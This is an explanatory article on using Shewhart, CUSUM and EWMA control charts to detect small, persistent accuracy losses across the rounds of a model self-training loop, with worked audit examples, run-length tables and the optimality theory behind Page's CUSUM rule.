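# Detecting Small Accuracy Losses Across Self-Training Rounds with CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts

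## Why one audit at a time misses a small, persistent loss

Self-training is a way to improve a machine-learning model with data that the model itself labelled or generated. In each round of a self-training loop, the model answers a batch of questions, an automatic rule picks the answers to learn from, and training on those answers produces a new model, which answers the next batch. The loop can lose a little accuracy in one round and carry the loss into every later one, and the loss may be too small for a check on any single round to show. A control chart, a tool engineers devised for factories, can help detect such a loss. It is a running record of a measurement with a limit drawn on it, and crossing the limit triggers an alarm.

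Self-training loops can work without tasks or answers from people. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a Challenger and a Solver from one language model. The Challenger earns reward for posing tasks near the limit of what the Solver can do, and the Solver earns reward for solving them. This procedure raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes both the long record of success with unlabelled data and the risk of model collapse, in which training on self-generated outputs progressively degrades a model, which can eventually lose the original data distribution.

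### What the loop's own measures leave out

Training loss and self-agreement take no extra work to compute in every round. Training loss measures how closely the model fits the answers it is training on, and self-agreement measures how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. Neither uses correct answers, so both can improve while accuracy falls.

Suppose a model answers one question 16 times, giving the wrong answer, C, nine times and the right answer, B, seven times. A majority rule makes C the training label, and after training the model answers C 12 times out of 16. Self-agreement on this question has risen from 56% to 75%, and the training loss has fallen because the model matches its label more often, but the share of correct answers has dropped from 44% to 25%. Agreement and loss would have moved the same way if the majority had been right,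 so nobody could distinguish the two cases using those measures alone.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this mechanism for a method that rewards a model for matching its own majority answer, and reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Something similar may have happened in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), where a small vision-language model produced seven reasoned answers per question, trained on the consensus, and then repeated the process with the updated model. Accuracy fell. The paper tentatively suggests that the seven answers were nearly alike, so the consensus came to reflect the model's biases and each round reinforced the early mistakes. In object detection, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) attributes the problem to the design of the loop,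 in which the model's output is the only supervision, confidence on the biased labels rises, and the next round admits more of them.

Agreement still helps to separate reliable answers from doubtful ones. In *MILES* (2026), an experiment with the language model GPT-4.1-mini, the self-made labels for which the model's answers agreed most were more accurate than its consensus answers as a whole, on every benchmark. But this is a comparison between questions at one moment, so it doesn't show whether average agreement changes with accuracy from one round to the next.

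### Audits and their sampling error

An audit gives the loop the outside reference it lacks. In an audit, somebody draws a random sample of a round's answers, or of its training labels, and checks each against a reliable reference answer. Here, "label" on its own means one of these reliable judgements, not a label the model makes for itself. Labels usually take a person's time, so the developer has a labeling budget, the total number of labels they can pay for over the whole loop.

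An audit only estimates accuracy from a sample. If the true accuracy is p and the audit has n labels, the number of right answers follows the binomial distribution, and the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 labels at 90% accuracy, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. In about 97% of such audits, the measured accuracy will be between 84% and 96% while the true accuracy stays at 90%.

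This example uses a loop of 12 rounds with a budget of 1,200 labels, 100 for each round's audit. The baseline, the accuracy expected while nothing has gone wrong, is 90%. In a step loss, accuracy falls once by 3 points, to 87%, and stays there. In a gradual loss, it falls by 1 point every round, so a loss that begins in the first round takes accuracy to 89% in that round and 78% in the twelfth.

The step loss is exactly one standard error, so a single audit can't reliably show whether it happened. An audit after the fall finds 13 errors on average, but about one audit in five finds at least that many when there has been no loss. Conversely, 23% of audits after the fall will show 90% accuracy or better. Comparing each audit with the one before is even less reliable, because both are noisy. A textbook on quality statistics from Iowa State University (2013) gives the standard error of a difference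 between two sample means as σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where σ is the standard deviation of one measurement. For two audits of 100 labels, it comes to 4.2 points. Adding labels reduces the standard error of an audit only slowly. Bringing it down to 1 point, so that the fall would be three standard errors, would take 900 labels in one round, which is three quarters of the budget.

An actual loop can break the assumptions behind these figures. If a developer estimates the baseline from a single audit of 100 labels, the estimate has a standard error of 3 points, which affects the chart in every round. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, warn that a chart generally needs impractically large preliminary samples to perform as it would with a known baseline, and that correlation between successive measurements can produce many misleading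 signals. This is a reason to draw fresh questions at random from the same mix each round, since the errors on a reused set of 100 questions will tend to repeat. A loop is also supposed to improve the model. If accuracy climbs to 93% and then drops back to 90%, a chart with its baseline at 90% will not register the drop as a loss.

### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart at Bell Labs in the late 1920s and early 1930s. He divided the variation in any process into an inherent part that remains even under the best care and a part with a specific cause that can be found and removed. His chart is a rule for guessing when the second part is present. After each sample, one plots a summary of it, usually with limits three standard errors either side of the baseline, and investigates if the point falls outside them. Zwetsloot and colleagues recount that Shewhart originally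 justified the limits by Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most about 11% of points from a stable process fall outside them, whatever the distribution. With normally distributed data, the figure is about 0.3%.

In the example the upper limit on errors is 10 + 3 × 3 = 19, so the chart gives an alarm at 20 errors or more. (A lower limit would signal improvement only at zero errors, which happens about once in 38,000 audits.) From the binomial distribution, a model that is still 90% accurate makes 20 or more errors, and so causes a false alarm, with probability 0.00198. The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of rounds to an alarm. With no loss present it is 1/0.00198, or about 505, because each audit is a separate trial with the same probability. Over the 12 planned rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2.4%.

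The normal distribution would have given a slightly smaller risk, 0.00135 on one side, because it doesn't account for the longer tail that error counts have above the mean when errors are rare. The difference is minor at 10 expected errors and grows as the expected count shrinks. In an example from NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, with 0.8 defects expected per sample, the usual three-standard-error limit raises the upper-side risk from 0.001 to 0.009. Splitting a labeling budget into very small audits causes the same problem.

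The same distribution applies after accuracy has fallen. For each accuracy level, the table gives the exact chance that an audit of 100 labels has 20 or more errors, and the mean wait for an alarm if accuracy stays at that level.

| True accuracy | Chance of an alarm in one round | Mean rounds to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (baseline) | 0.2% | 505 |
| 89% | 0.6% | 170 |
| 88% | 1.5% | 68 |
| 87% | 3.2% | 31 |
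| 85% | 10.7% | 9.4 |
| 80% | 54% | 1.9 |

The detection delay is the number of rounds from the start of a loss to the alarm. For the step loss, the mean delay is 31 rounds, but the loop lasts 12. Even if the loss starts in the first round, the chance that any of the 12 audits gives an alarm is only 32%. The gradual loss grows by a point a round, moving down the table, and reaches 10 points before a single audit has a better than even chance of an alarm. The smaller chances from earlier rounds do add up, however.

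The same problem occurs with normally distributed measurements. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the ARL of a two-sided Shewhart chart as 370 with no change and 43.9 after a shift of one standard deviation. The chart works well for large shifts, where one sample is enough, and for isolated bad samples. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that the field calls a shift small if it is up to one standard error and large if it is over three, which reflects statistical significance and not necessarily practical importance. A three-point loss of accuracy may matter a great deal to a model's user, and it counts as a small shift only because the audit has 100 labels.

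### Adding up the rounds

The Shewhart rule uses each audit once and then discards it. If six audits after the step loss find 12, 15, 11, 14, 13 and 13 errors, the chart gives no alarm because none of the counts is near 20. Together they make 78 errors in 600 labels, where the baseline predicts 60 with a standard deviation of 7.3. A total that high would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

Summing errors across rounds helps because the loss accumulates faster than the noise. After m rounds, the step loss has added 3m extra errors on average, while the standard deviation of the total has grown only to 3√m. The average excess is therefore √m standard deviations, which is one after a single round, two after four, and three after nine. Any loss that persists, however small, will eventually stand out in the running total.

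A plain running total has two defects, however. First, it includes the good rounds before the loss began, which dilute the evidence. If the loss begins in round 7, the total for all twelve rounds is only about 1.7 standard errors above expectation, against 2.4 for the last six alone, but nobody knows in advance where to start counting. Second, each check of the total is another chance for a false alarm, so a limit that would be right for one check is too lax for twelve.

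Two later charts deal with both. E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up each round's shortfall from the baseline, minus a small allowance, and resets to zero whenever the sum would turn negative, so a run of good rounds cannot hide a later loss. In 1959, S. W. Roberts proposed the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which gives older audits geometrically less weight. Both charts have limits calculated for repeated audits. According to *XCHART Statement*, part of the documentation for the statistics package SAS, a CUSUM has the advantage over a Shewhart chart for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations, a range that includes the example's step loss.

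Anyone running such a chart on a loop still has two decisions to make, and one is where to set the alarm limit. Lowering the Shewhart limit in the example from 20 errors to 16, two standard errors above the baseline, cuts the mean delay for the step loss from 31 rounds to 4.5 but raises the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the 12 rounds from 2.4% to 39%. Statistics alone can't determine the right balance. NIST calls the customary risk of two in a thousand purely arbitrary. Zwetsloot and colleagues find that most research assumes an ARL of 200 or 370 with no change present, and they recommend weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missed alarms for each application. In a self-training loop, a false alarm means a halt and probably a larger check, while a missed alarm means more rounds of training on worsening data.

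The developer also has to decide when to use the labels. One plan uses 100 in every round, and another uses 400 in a periodic audit every fourth round. The larger audit halves the standard error to 1.5 points, but a loss can continue for up to three rounds before anyone checks. A third plan reserves some labels for a triggered audit, which takes place only in response to a weak result or a label-free signal. This saves labels only if the trigger responds when accuracy falls, and the 16 answers above show how self-agreement can fail to do so.

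## What has been proved about the CUSUM rule

The quickest-detection problem is the exact mathematical form of the trade-off between a short delay and few false alarms. Measurements arrive one at a time, following one probability distribution, f₀, up to some unknown moment and another, f₁, from then on. After each measurement, one must either raise an alarm or wait for the next. The aim is to find the rule with the shortest delay among all those that keep false alarms within a set limit. In the running example, each measurement is the number of errors in an audit of 100 labels, f₀ is its distribution at 90% accuracy, and f₁ is its distribution after accuracy falls to 87%.

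Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) note in *Quickest Change Detection* that Shewhart and Page wanted rules that were easy to apply and worked well, rather than rules they could prove to be the best. Later proofs showed that Page's CUSUM is the best rule in several precise senses, under assumptions that a training loop only partly meets.

### Deriving the rule

The theory starts from the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's probability after the loss to its probability before. A wrong answer has probability 0.13 after the step loss and 0.10 before it, so it scores ln(0.13/0.10) = +0.262. A correct answer scores ln(0.87/0.90) = −0.034. An audit of 100 answers with x errors therefore scores 0.262x − 0.034(100 − x), which is zero at about 11.4 errors, so eleven errors are weak evidence against a loss and twelve are weak evidence for one.

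With no loss, an audit has ten errors on average and a mean score of −0.43. After the loss, it has 13 errors on average and a mean score of +0.46. For any two different distributions, the expected log-likelihood ratio is likewise negative before the change and positive after it, and Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) base their account of the CUSUM on this property in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. A single score is weak evidence, because its standard deviation is between 0.9 and 1, about twice the size of either mean. The running total is more useful because it tends to drift down while nothing is wrong and up after a loss, so its lowest point should fall close to the round in which the loss began.

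Page's rule measures how far the running total has risen above its lowest point so far, and gives an alarm when this rise, the CUSUM, reaches a limit, h. Updating it doesn't require the past totals. If W is the current CUSUM and s is the score of the new audit, the next value is W + s, or zero if W + s is negative. The table applies the rule to six invented audits of a healthy model, and then to the six audits after the step loss that the Shewhart chart missed.

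| Round | Errors in 100 | Score | Running total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.72 | −0.72 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | −0.13 | −0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | −1.02 | −1.88 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | +0.17 | −1.71 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.43 | −2.14 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | −1.32 | −3.45 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | +0.17 | −3.29 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 15 | +1.05 | −2.23 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 11 | −0.13 | −2.37 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 14 | +0.76 | −1.61 | 1.85 |
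| 11 | 13 | +0.46 | −1.15 | 2.31 |
| 12 | 13 | +0.46 | −0.69 | 2.77 |

At round 12 the running total is still negative, because the six good rounds outweigh the six bad ones. The CUSUM is at 2.77, which equals the evidence from rounds 7 to 12.

The CUSUM resets at zero because nobody knows when the loss began. Suppose we add up the scores from each possible starting round to the present and keep the largest sum. The round that gives this sum is the most likely starting round, assuming a loss has occurred. If every sum is negative, the audits so far fit "no loss yet" better than a loss beginning in any past round. The best guess is then that any loss lies in the future, and the evidence for a future loss is zero, so the CUSUM is zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that this maximum over starting rounds is the same statistic as Page's recursion.

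Dividing the scores by 0.296, the difference between the two weights, gives a version one can keep by hand. The total starts at zero, and each audit adds the number of errors minus 11.44, with any negative total reset to zero. The allowance is the 1.44 by which 11.44 exceeds the baseline of ten errors.

### Information per label

The mean score after the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how easily one can tell them apart from data. For a fall from 90% to 87%, it is 0.0046 per label, or 0.46 per audit. The per-audit value is roughly half the square of the loss measured in standard errors, and the loss here is one standard error. Halving the loss therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

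A three-point drop is harder to detect on a difficult set of questions. If the model began at 50% accuracy and fell to 47%, each label would contribute only 0.0018, about two fifths as much, because answers vary more at 50%.

### Lorden's theorem and what it predicts

Calling a rule optimal requires a single number for its delay, but the delay depends on when the loss begins and on what the audits showed before then. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, used the worst case, which is the largest mean delay over every possible starting round and every possible history of earlier audits. The criterion compares only rules whose ARL with no loss present is at least some chosen number.

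The worst-case mean delay is easy to find for the CUSUM, though it is hard to find for most rules. The statistic is never below zero, so the mean delay is longest when the statistic is at zero just before the loss begins. Because the statistic also starts at zero, the worst-case delay equals the mean delay for a loss that begins in round 1.

Lorden's theory guarantees that the ARL with no loss is at least e^h when the alarm limit is h. It also shows that, as the required ARL grows, the CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches ln(ARL) divided by the information per observation, and that no other rule with the same ARL can do better in the limit. Lorden derived this lower bound on delay from an older theorem about Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which adds up the same scores until the total crosses either an upper or a lower boundary. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that,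 for independent and identically distributed data, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Page's rule in effect repeats this test with the lower boundary at zero, starting a new test each time one ends at that boundary.

When there is no loss, the mean number of rounds to an alarm is at least e^h, where h is the alarm threshold. The proof uses a sum R, which has one term for each round in which the loss could have begun. Each term is the likelihood ratio of all the audits since that round. While there is no loss, each new audit has a mean likelihood ratio of 1, and each round adds one more possible starting point, so R rises by 1 per round on average. The mean of R at the alarm therefore equals the mean number of rounds to the alarm. The CUSUM is the logarithm of the largest term in R, so when it reaches h, R is at least e^h, and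 the mean number of rounds must be too.

For an ARL of 500, the bound gives a limit of ln 500 = 6.21, or 21 errors on the hand-kept version. Dividing 6.21 by 0.46 gives a delay of about 13 rounds for the step loss, against 31 for the Shewhart chart with nearly the same guaranteed ARL. The loop is shorter than 13 rounds, and when it ended, the six bad audits in the table had accumulated only 2.77, less than half the limit.

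However, the bound is loose, partly because R is a sum and can be much larger than its largest term. For the six bad audits alone, R is 43.6, while the largest term is 15.9. The CUSUM also tends to jump past its limit instead of landing on it. With a limit of 6.21, an approximation that allows for both effects gives an ARL of roughly 3,000 rounds, six times the guaranteed minimum. To get an ARL of 500, a developer could lower the limit to about 4.4, which reduces the mean delay to about ten rounds. The delay can be below the theoretical floor of 13 because the floor holds only as the ARL goes to infinity, and 500 isn't large enough for it to be accurate. The formula is still useful for comparing losses of different sizes, but a developer should calculate the limit for an actual chart.

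Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the restriction to very large ARLs. Under Lorden's worst-case criterion, Page's rule is exactly optimal: for any ARL it can attain, no other rule with that ARL, including Shewhart and EWMA charts, has a shorter worst-case delay. This result depends on the criterion. Xie and colleagues describe another, the probability of detecting the change in the round in which it occurs, and by that measure the Shewhart chart is optimal. The Shewhart chart is therefore the better choice for a developer who has to catch a collapse at once and doesn't mind missing a slow decline.

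### Other ways to count the delay

Lorden's criterion can seem too pessimistic, because it allows the history before the loss to be as unfavourable as possible. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) proposed averaging over the histories that have not yet caused an alarm and taking the worst case only over the starting round. The two measures are equal for the CUSUM, since both are worst when the loss begins in round 1. They are also equal for the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which gives an alarm when R itself crosses a limit. This rule therefore cannot do better than the CUSUM under Pollak's criterion, because the CUSUM is optimal under Lorden's. Modified versions that start R at a chosen value instead of zero can do slightly better under Pollak's criterion. Pollak's own version uses a random starting value, and the difference between its delay and the best possible delay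 shrinks to zero as the ARL grows. Yakir's *A note on optimal detection of a change in distribution* found this version to be strictly optimal for a slightly different formulation of the problem. The CUSUM is optimal in the weaker sense that the ratio of its delay to the best possible delay goes to 1. These refinements concern very large ARLs and matter little to someone running 12 rounds.

The choice between Lorden's and Pollak's criteria depends on whether the data can influence the time of the loss. *Sequential Change Detection Revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) puts the criteria in one framework by treating that time as random. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain the result with an imagined adversary who times the change to make the delay as long as possible. The delay is Lorden's if the adversary can see the measurements and Pollak's if not. In a self-training loop, a developer who loosens the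 filter on training answers after a good audit makes a loss more likely just when the CUSUM is at or near zero, which is the case Lorden's criterion covers. If the developer makes no changes in response to audits, Pollak's is the more natural choice.

A. N. Shiryaev's version, from the early 1960s, assigns probabilities to the round in which the loss begins instead of assuming the worst case. In each round, the loss begins with the same small probability if it has not already begun. Karunamuni and Zhang summarise the solution in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*: stop as soon as the probability that the loss has already begun exceeds a fixed level. This rule minimises the average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. A level of 95% keeps the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less.

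This version gives a number that is easy to understand, but it needs a prior that is hard to justify. Suppose a loss has a 5% chance of beginning in each round, which gives a 46% chance that one begins within 12 rounds. If the six bad audits are the first six of the loop, the probability that a loss has begun is 74% after the sixth. With a 1% chance per round, the same audits give 31%. Someone who has run many similar loops could estimate the rate from them, but for a first loop it would be a guess.

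Veeravalli and Banerjee tested the formulas for Shiryaev's rule against simulations of a one-standard-deviation shift in normal data, which is nearly the example's step loss, with a 1% chance of a change at each step. At a false-alarm probability of about 12%, the mean delay was 6.9 steps in simulation and 10.3 by the formula, which included a correction for jumping past the limit. At 0.56%, the figures were 13.9 and 16.6, and at about six in a million they were 27.6 and 30.2. The formula was therefore around three steps too high in each case, which is a serious error only when the delay is short, as it must be in a 12-round loop.

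### How far a training loop fits the assumptions

The theorems of Lorden and Moustakides assume that the baseline is known, that audits are independent, that the size of the loss is known, and that there is a single, lasting change. A training loop can violate all four assumptions, and each violation has different consequences.

An error in the baseline does the most damage. Veeravalli and Banerjee consider a known baseline reasonable when changes are rare or when there is time to estimate it beforehand, but a short loop leaves little time for that. If the model's real error rate at the start is 11% instead of 10%, the ARL of the chart with the limit of 6.21 drops from about 3,000 rounds to about 150. At 12%, it drops to about 30, because the mean score is above zero even without a loss. A baseline estimated from one audit can easily be off by that much.

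Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, suggests a way to handle an uncertain baseline. Most research fixes the frequency of false alarms at a given baseline and tries to minimise the detection delay. Mei does the reverse, fixing a required delay at a given bad distribution and minimising the frequency of false alarms. This could suit a self-training loop well, as a developer may be unsure whether the model's accuracy starts at 89% or 91% but sure that 87% is unacceptable.

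Audits that reuse the same 100 questions are not independent. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 90%, but by chance it gets the same 13 questions wrong in every audit. Each audit then adds 0.46 to the CUSUM, which gives a false alarm by round 14.

T. L. Lai extended Lorden's theory to dependent data in the 1990s. The rule keeps its form, but each score now uses the probability of the new result given all the earlier ones. The false-alarm bound of e^h still holds, and the delay is still about ln(ARL) divided by an information rate, provided that the average score after the change settles at some positive value. This condition is hard to meet with fixed questions. When the model loses accuracy, a few answers change from right to wrong, and the audit after the loss registers them. If later audits only repeat those answers, they add almost no evidence. Lai's theorem is therefore a reason to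 use fresh questions, because a long series of audits is worth more than one only if the later audits add new information. Even with fresh questions, randomness in training may make the accuracy of successive models vary by a point or so. Error counts will then vary more than under a binomial distribution, and false alarms will be more frequent than calculated.

The last assumption, a single permanent change, matches the step loss in the example exactly but not the gradual one. If the model recovers from a step loss after three rounds, the CUSUM will have gained about 1.4 on average and will fall back by the same amount in about three more, which seems acceptable because the accuracy loss is gone too. A gradual loss has no fixed f₁, so neither Lorden's lower bound nor Moustakides's theorem applies to it directly. *Detecting a Change in Regression* extends Lorden's approach to problems that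 include a change of slope over time. Xie and colleagues describe changes that pass through several phases as an area of recent research.

### When nobody knows the size of the loss

Page's rule requires choosing a value for the error rate after the loss, and the example used 13%. The table gives the information per label for several losses from a 90% baseline. The third column is the number of labels that Lorden's formula gives for an ARL of 500 rounds when the chart is set for exactly that loss. The last column is the mean score per audit when the chart is set for a 3-point loss, whatever the actual loss is.

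| Actual loss | Information per label | Labels to an alarm, size known | Mean score, chart set for 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.0005 | 11,500 | −0.13 |
| 2 points | 0.0021 | 2,960 | +0.17 |
| 3 points | 0.0046 | 1,350 | +0.46 |
| 5 points | 0.0122 | 510 | +1.05 |
| 10 points | 0.0444 | 140 | +2.54 |

A chart set for too small a loss detects large losses somewhat more slowly than it could. On a 10-point loss, the 3-point chart has a mean score of 2.54 per audit, compared with 4.44 for a chart set for 10 points. Setting the chart for too large a loss is worse. On a 1-point loss, the 3-point chart's mean score is negative, so it gives an alarm only after a chance run of bad audits. But the table shows that no choice of chart would find a persistent 1-point loss within 1,200 labels at this ARL.

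Lorden (1971) also proposed the generalised likelihood-ratio rule for losses of unknown size. For each possible starting round, the rule estimates the error rate from the audits since then and uses that estimate in place of the assumed 13%. The statistic is the largest result over all starting rounds. For the six bad audits, the estimate is 78 errors in 600, or 13%, so the statistic equals the CUSUM's 2.77. If each of these audits had shown 20 errors, the statistic would have passed 6.21 at the second audit, and the 3-point CUSUM would have passed it at the third. Lorden proved that, as the ARL grows, for a loss of any size this rule has the same delay, to a first approximation, as a CUSUM set for that size.

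The estimate changes with every audit, so there is no simple recursion, and the chart has to keep the whole history and repeat the calculation for each starting round. Lai showed that a window of recent observations can be enough if its length suits the ARL. The extra computation matters for a stream of sensor readings, but a loop of 12 audits needs only 12 short sums. Slower detection matters more here. Choosing the most favourable error rate for every stretch of audits makes chance runs of errors look more convincing, so the limit has to be higher for the same ARL, and a chart set for the loss that actually occurs will detect it faster.

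This extra delay is easy to bound for a mixture rule, which averages the likelihood ratio over several candidate losses with fixed weights instead of estimating the loss. Its ARL is at least 1/α if the limit on the averaged ratio is 1/α. With the five losses in the table weighted equally, the average is always at least a fifth of any one ratio, so on the log scale the rule is at most ln 5 = 1.61 behind a CUSUM set for the actual loss with the same limit. That adds at most about 3.5 rounds for the 3-point loss and less than half a round for the 10-point loss. The delay is usually shorter because the ratios for neighbouring losses also add to the average.

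In a loop of 12 rounds, 3.5 is a lot to give up for flexibility. A simpler option is to set an ordinary CUSUM for the smallest loss that would justify stopping the loop. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe research on robust rules of this kind, which are designed for the least favourable change in a range. These rules aren't optimal for every loss in the range, but at moderate false-alarm rates they can do significantly better than the generalised likelihood-ratio rule for some losses, and they keep Page's simple recursion. A developer who would accept a 2-point loss but not a 3-point one would again use the weights 0.262 and 0.034.

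## Calculated delays and false alarms of CUSUM and EWMA charts

The limit theorems apply to very large ARLs, so the delays and false alarms of a chart for a short loop have to be calculated separately. Statisticians have done such calculations for CUSUM and EWMA charts for decades, mostly for normally distributed measurements. The same methods work for counts of wrong answers.

### The CUSUM in accuracy points

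In the running example, the CUSUM is easiest to keep in percentage points of accuracy. After each audit, the developer subtracts the measured accuracy from 90, subtracts an allowance of 1.5, and adds the result to the total, which never falls below zero, as before. The chart gives an alarm if the total exceeds 15. An audit at 87% adds 1.5 points to the total, and an audit at 90% subtracts 1.5.

The allowance is half the loss the chart is meant to find, and it is almost the same as the 1.44 errors from the likelihood calculation. For the twelve invented audits in the last section, the total is zero after round 6 and then goes to 0.5, 4, 3.5, 6, 7.5 and 9, so this chart doesn't give an alarm either.

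Textbooks give the allowance k and the limit h in standard errors. One standard error is 3 points here, so this chart has k = 0.5 and h = 5, one of the most widely tabulated designs.

### How run lengths are computed

Before an alarm, the total can take only 31 values, from 0 to 15 in steps of half a point. The next value depends only on the present value and the new audit, so the total follows a Markov chain. If the total is 9 and the next audit has 13 errors, the total becomes 10.5. With no accuracy loss, this step has a binomial probability of 7.4%.

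The mean number of rounds to an alarm from any starting value is one plus the probability-weighted average of the means for the possible next values, counting an alarm as zero. This gives 31 equations with 31 unknowns, and the ARL is the solution for a starting total of zero. Raising the matrix of step probabilities to the nth power also gives the chance of an alarm by round n. Brook and Evans published this method for the CUSUM in 1972.

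Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, adapted the Markov chain method to the EWMA with normal data. Because the EWMA statistic can take any value, they divided the range between the limits into as many as 83 strips, treated each strip as one state, and extrapolated to infinitely many strips. Their results agreed to about three significant digits with those of Crowder, who had solved integral equations. Their results differed from older published figures for charts with long memories, and they traced the difference to an algorithm that had not converged.

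An integral equation expresses the same relation between present and future means without dividing the range into strips. The statistics package JMP calculates its CUSUM ARLs with a method of this kind, which Goel and Wu published in 1971, using 24 points (*Statistical Details for Average Run Length*, 2026). A simpler method is to simulate thousands of runs and average their lengths. Without a loss, the standard deviation of the run lengths is about equal to their mean, so 10,000 runs give an ARL to within about 1%. Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024) is free R software that calculates ARLs and run-length quantiles for both charts.

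All of these methods calculate results from a model that assumes independent audits and a known baseline. They cannot show whether a training loop fits that model. The error-count figures below are rounded approximations to the Markov-chain calculation, and the figures from published tables are for normally distributed data.

### The textbook figures and the theoretical bound

For a CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, JMP gives an ARL of 465 with no change and 10.4 after a shift of one standard error. The Shewhart chart's ARL for the same shift is about 44. These figures are for two-sided charts, which look for improvements as well as losses. The example needs to detect only losses, and a one-sided CUSUM chart has about half as many false alarms, so its ARL with no change is about 930.

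The longer upper tail of error counts reduces the ARL of the chart in accuracy points from 930 to about 700. The mean delay for the step loss is still about ten rounds.

The theoretical guarantee of an average of at least e^h rounds between false alarms is much lower than the calculated averages. With normal data and this design, it is e⁵ = 148 rounds, compared with a calculated 930. With error counts, a limit of 15 points corresponds to a log-likelihood ratio of 4.6, so the guarantee is about 100 rounds, compared with 700. The bound is still useful when the average is hard to calculate. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) proves the same bound for a version of the chart that estimates the size of the loss from recent observations.

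### The EWMA chart

Roberts originally called the EWMA chart the geometric moving average chart, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. The average starts at the baseline. After each audit, the new average is λ times the new measurement plus (1 − λ) times the previous average, with λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the latest audit has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. With λ = 1, the chart uses only the latest measurement and is the same as a Shewhart chart.

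If a single audit has standard error σ, the EWMA after i audits has a standard error of

σ × √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2i)] ).

The part in square brackets approaches 1 as the audits accumulate. With λ = 0.2, λ/(2 − λ) is 1/9, so the standard error approaches σ/3, or 1 point in the example. It is 0.6 points in the first round and 0.86 points in the third.

The control limit is a multiple, L, of this standard error. Many charts use the settled value from the start, which is simpler but makes them insensitive in early rounds. For λ = 0.2, Lucas and Saccucci give L = 2.962 for an ARL of 500, which puts the settled lower limit at 87.0%. An alarm in the first round requires 25 errors with this limit, but only 19 with the limit that varies over time. This difference matters because the loop has only 12 rounds.

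On the twelve invented audits, the EWMA is 90.5% after the six good rounds and falls to 87.9% by round 12. At that point the EWMA is about 70% of the way from the baseline to its limit and the CUSUM is at 60% of its limit, so neither chart gives an alarm.

*A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring* (Muritala, Brown and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the early rounds. It derives exact time-varying limits for a chart of yes-or-no data and recommends a weight of 0.2 when the size of the shift is unknown. In simulations with an ARL of 370, the chart took three to six samples to detect a 20-point shift and 23 to 30 to detect a 5-point shift.

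Those delays don't apply to the example. The baseline proportion in the simulations was 50%, where the binomial distribution is symmetric, and the limits would need recalculating for a baseline of 90%. The chart also averages a standardised running total of all the data since monitoring began, so good rounds before a loss weaken the evidence of it, as they do in a plain total. For an ordinary EWMA, the formula above is exact for error counts if the audits are independent, and only the choice of L depends on the shape of the distribution.

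### Comparing the charts

The table gives the mean number of rounds to an alarm for losses of several sizes, converted to points for audits of 100 labels. The Shewhart and EWMA figures are from Lucas and Saccucci's tables for an ARL of 500. The CUSUM figures are for the standard design, whose ARL of 465 gives it a very slight advantage.

| Loss | Shewhart | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.05 | CUSUM |
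|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 201 | 41.8 | 28.8 | 38.0 |
| 3 points | 54.6 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| 4.5 points | 17.9 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| 6 points | 7.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 9 points | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The detection delays of the CUSUM and the EWMA with λ = 0.2 differ by less than half a round for losses of 3 points or more. Lucas and Saccucci compared the two charts more closely by matching an EWMA to the CUSUM at an ARL of 465. The EWMA was usually faster for shifts up to about the size it was designed for and slower for larger ones. They saw little practical difference and suggested choosing on other grounds, such as which chart people already use. The Shewhart chart is faster than either only for losses of about three standard errors or more.

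The best weight λ depends on the size of the loss. For an ARL of 500, Lucas and Saccucci found the shortest delay with λ near 0.05 for a shift of half a standard error, 0.12 to 0.15 for one standard error, and about 0.36 for two. The choice doesn't have to be precise, since at one standard error the best weight gives a mean delay of 10.2 rounds and λ = 0.2 gives 10.5.

### After a run of good rounds

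Unlike the CUSUM, the EWMA can be slower to detect a loss after a run of good audits, because they lift the average above the baseline and the loss must first cancel that gain. Suppose training raises accuracy to 93% for long enough that the average also reaches 93%, and accuracy then falls to 87%. The average takes eight rounds to come down to 88%, compared with five if it had started at 90%. The CUSUM avoids this extra delay because it resets at zero.

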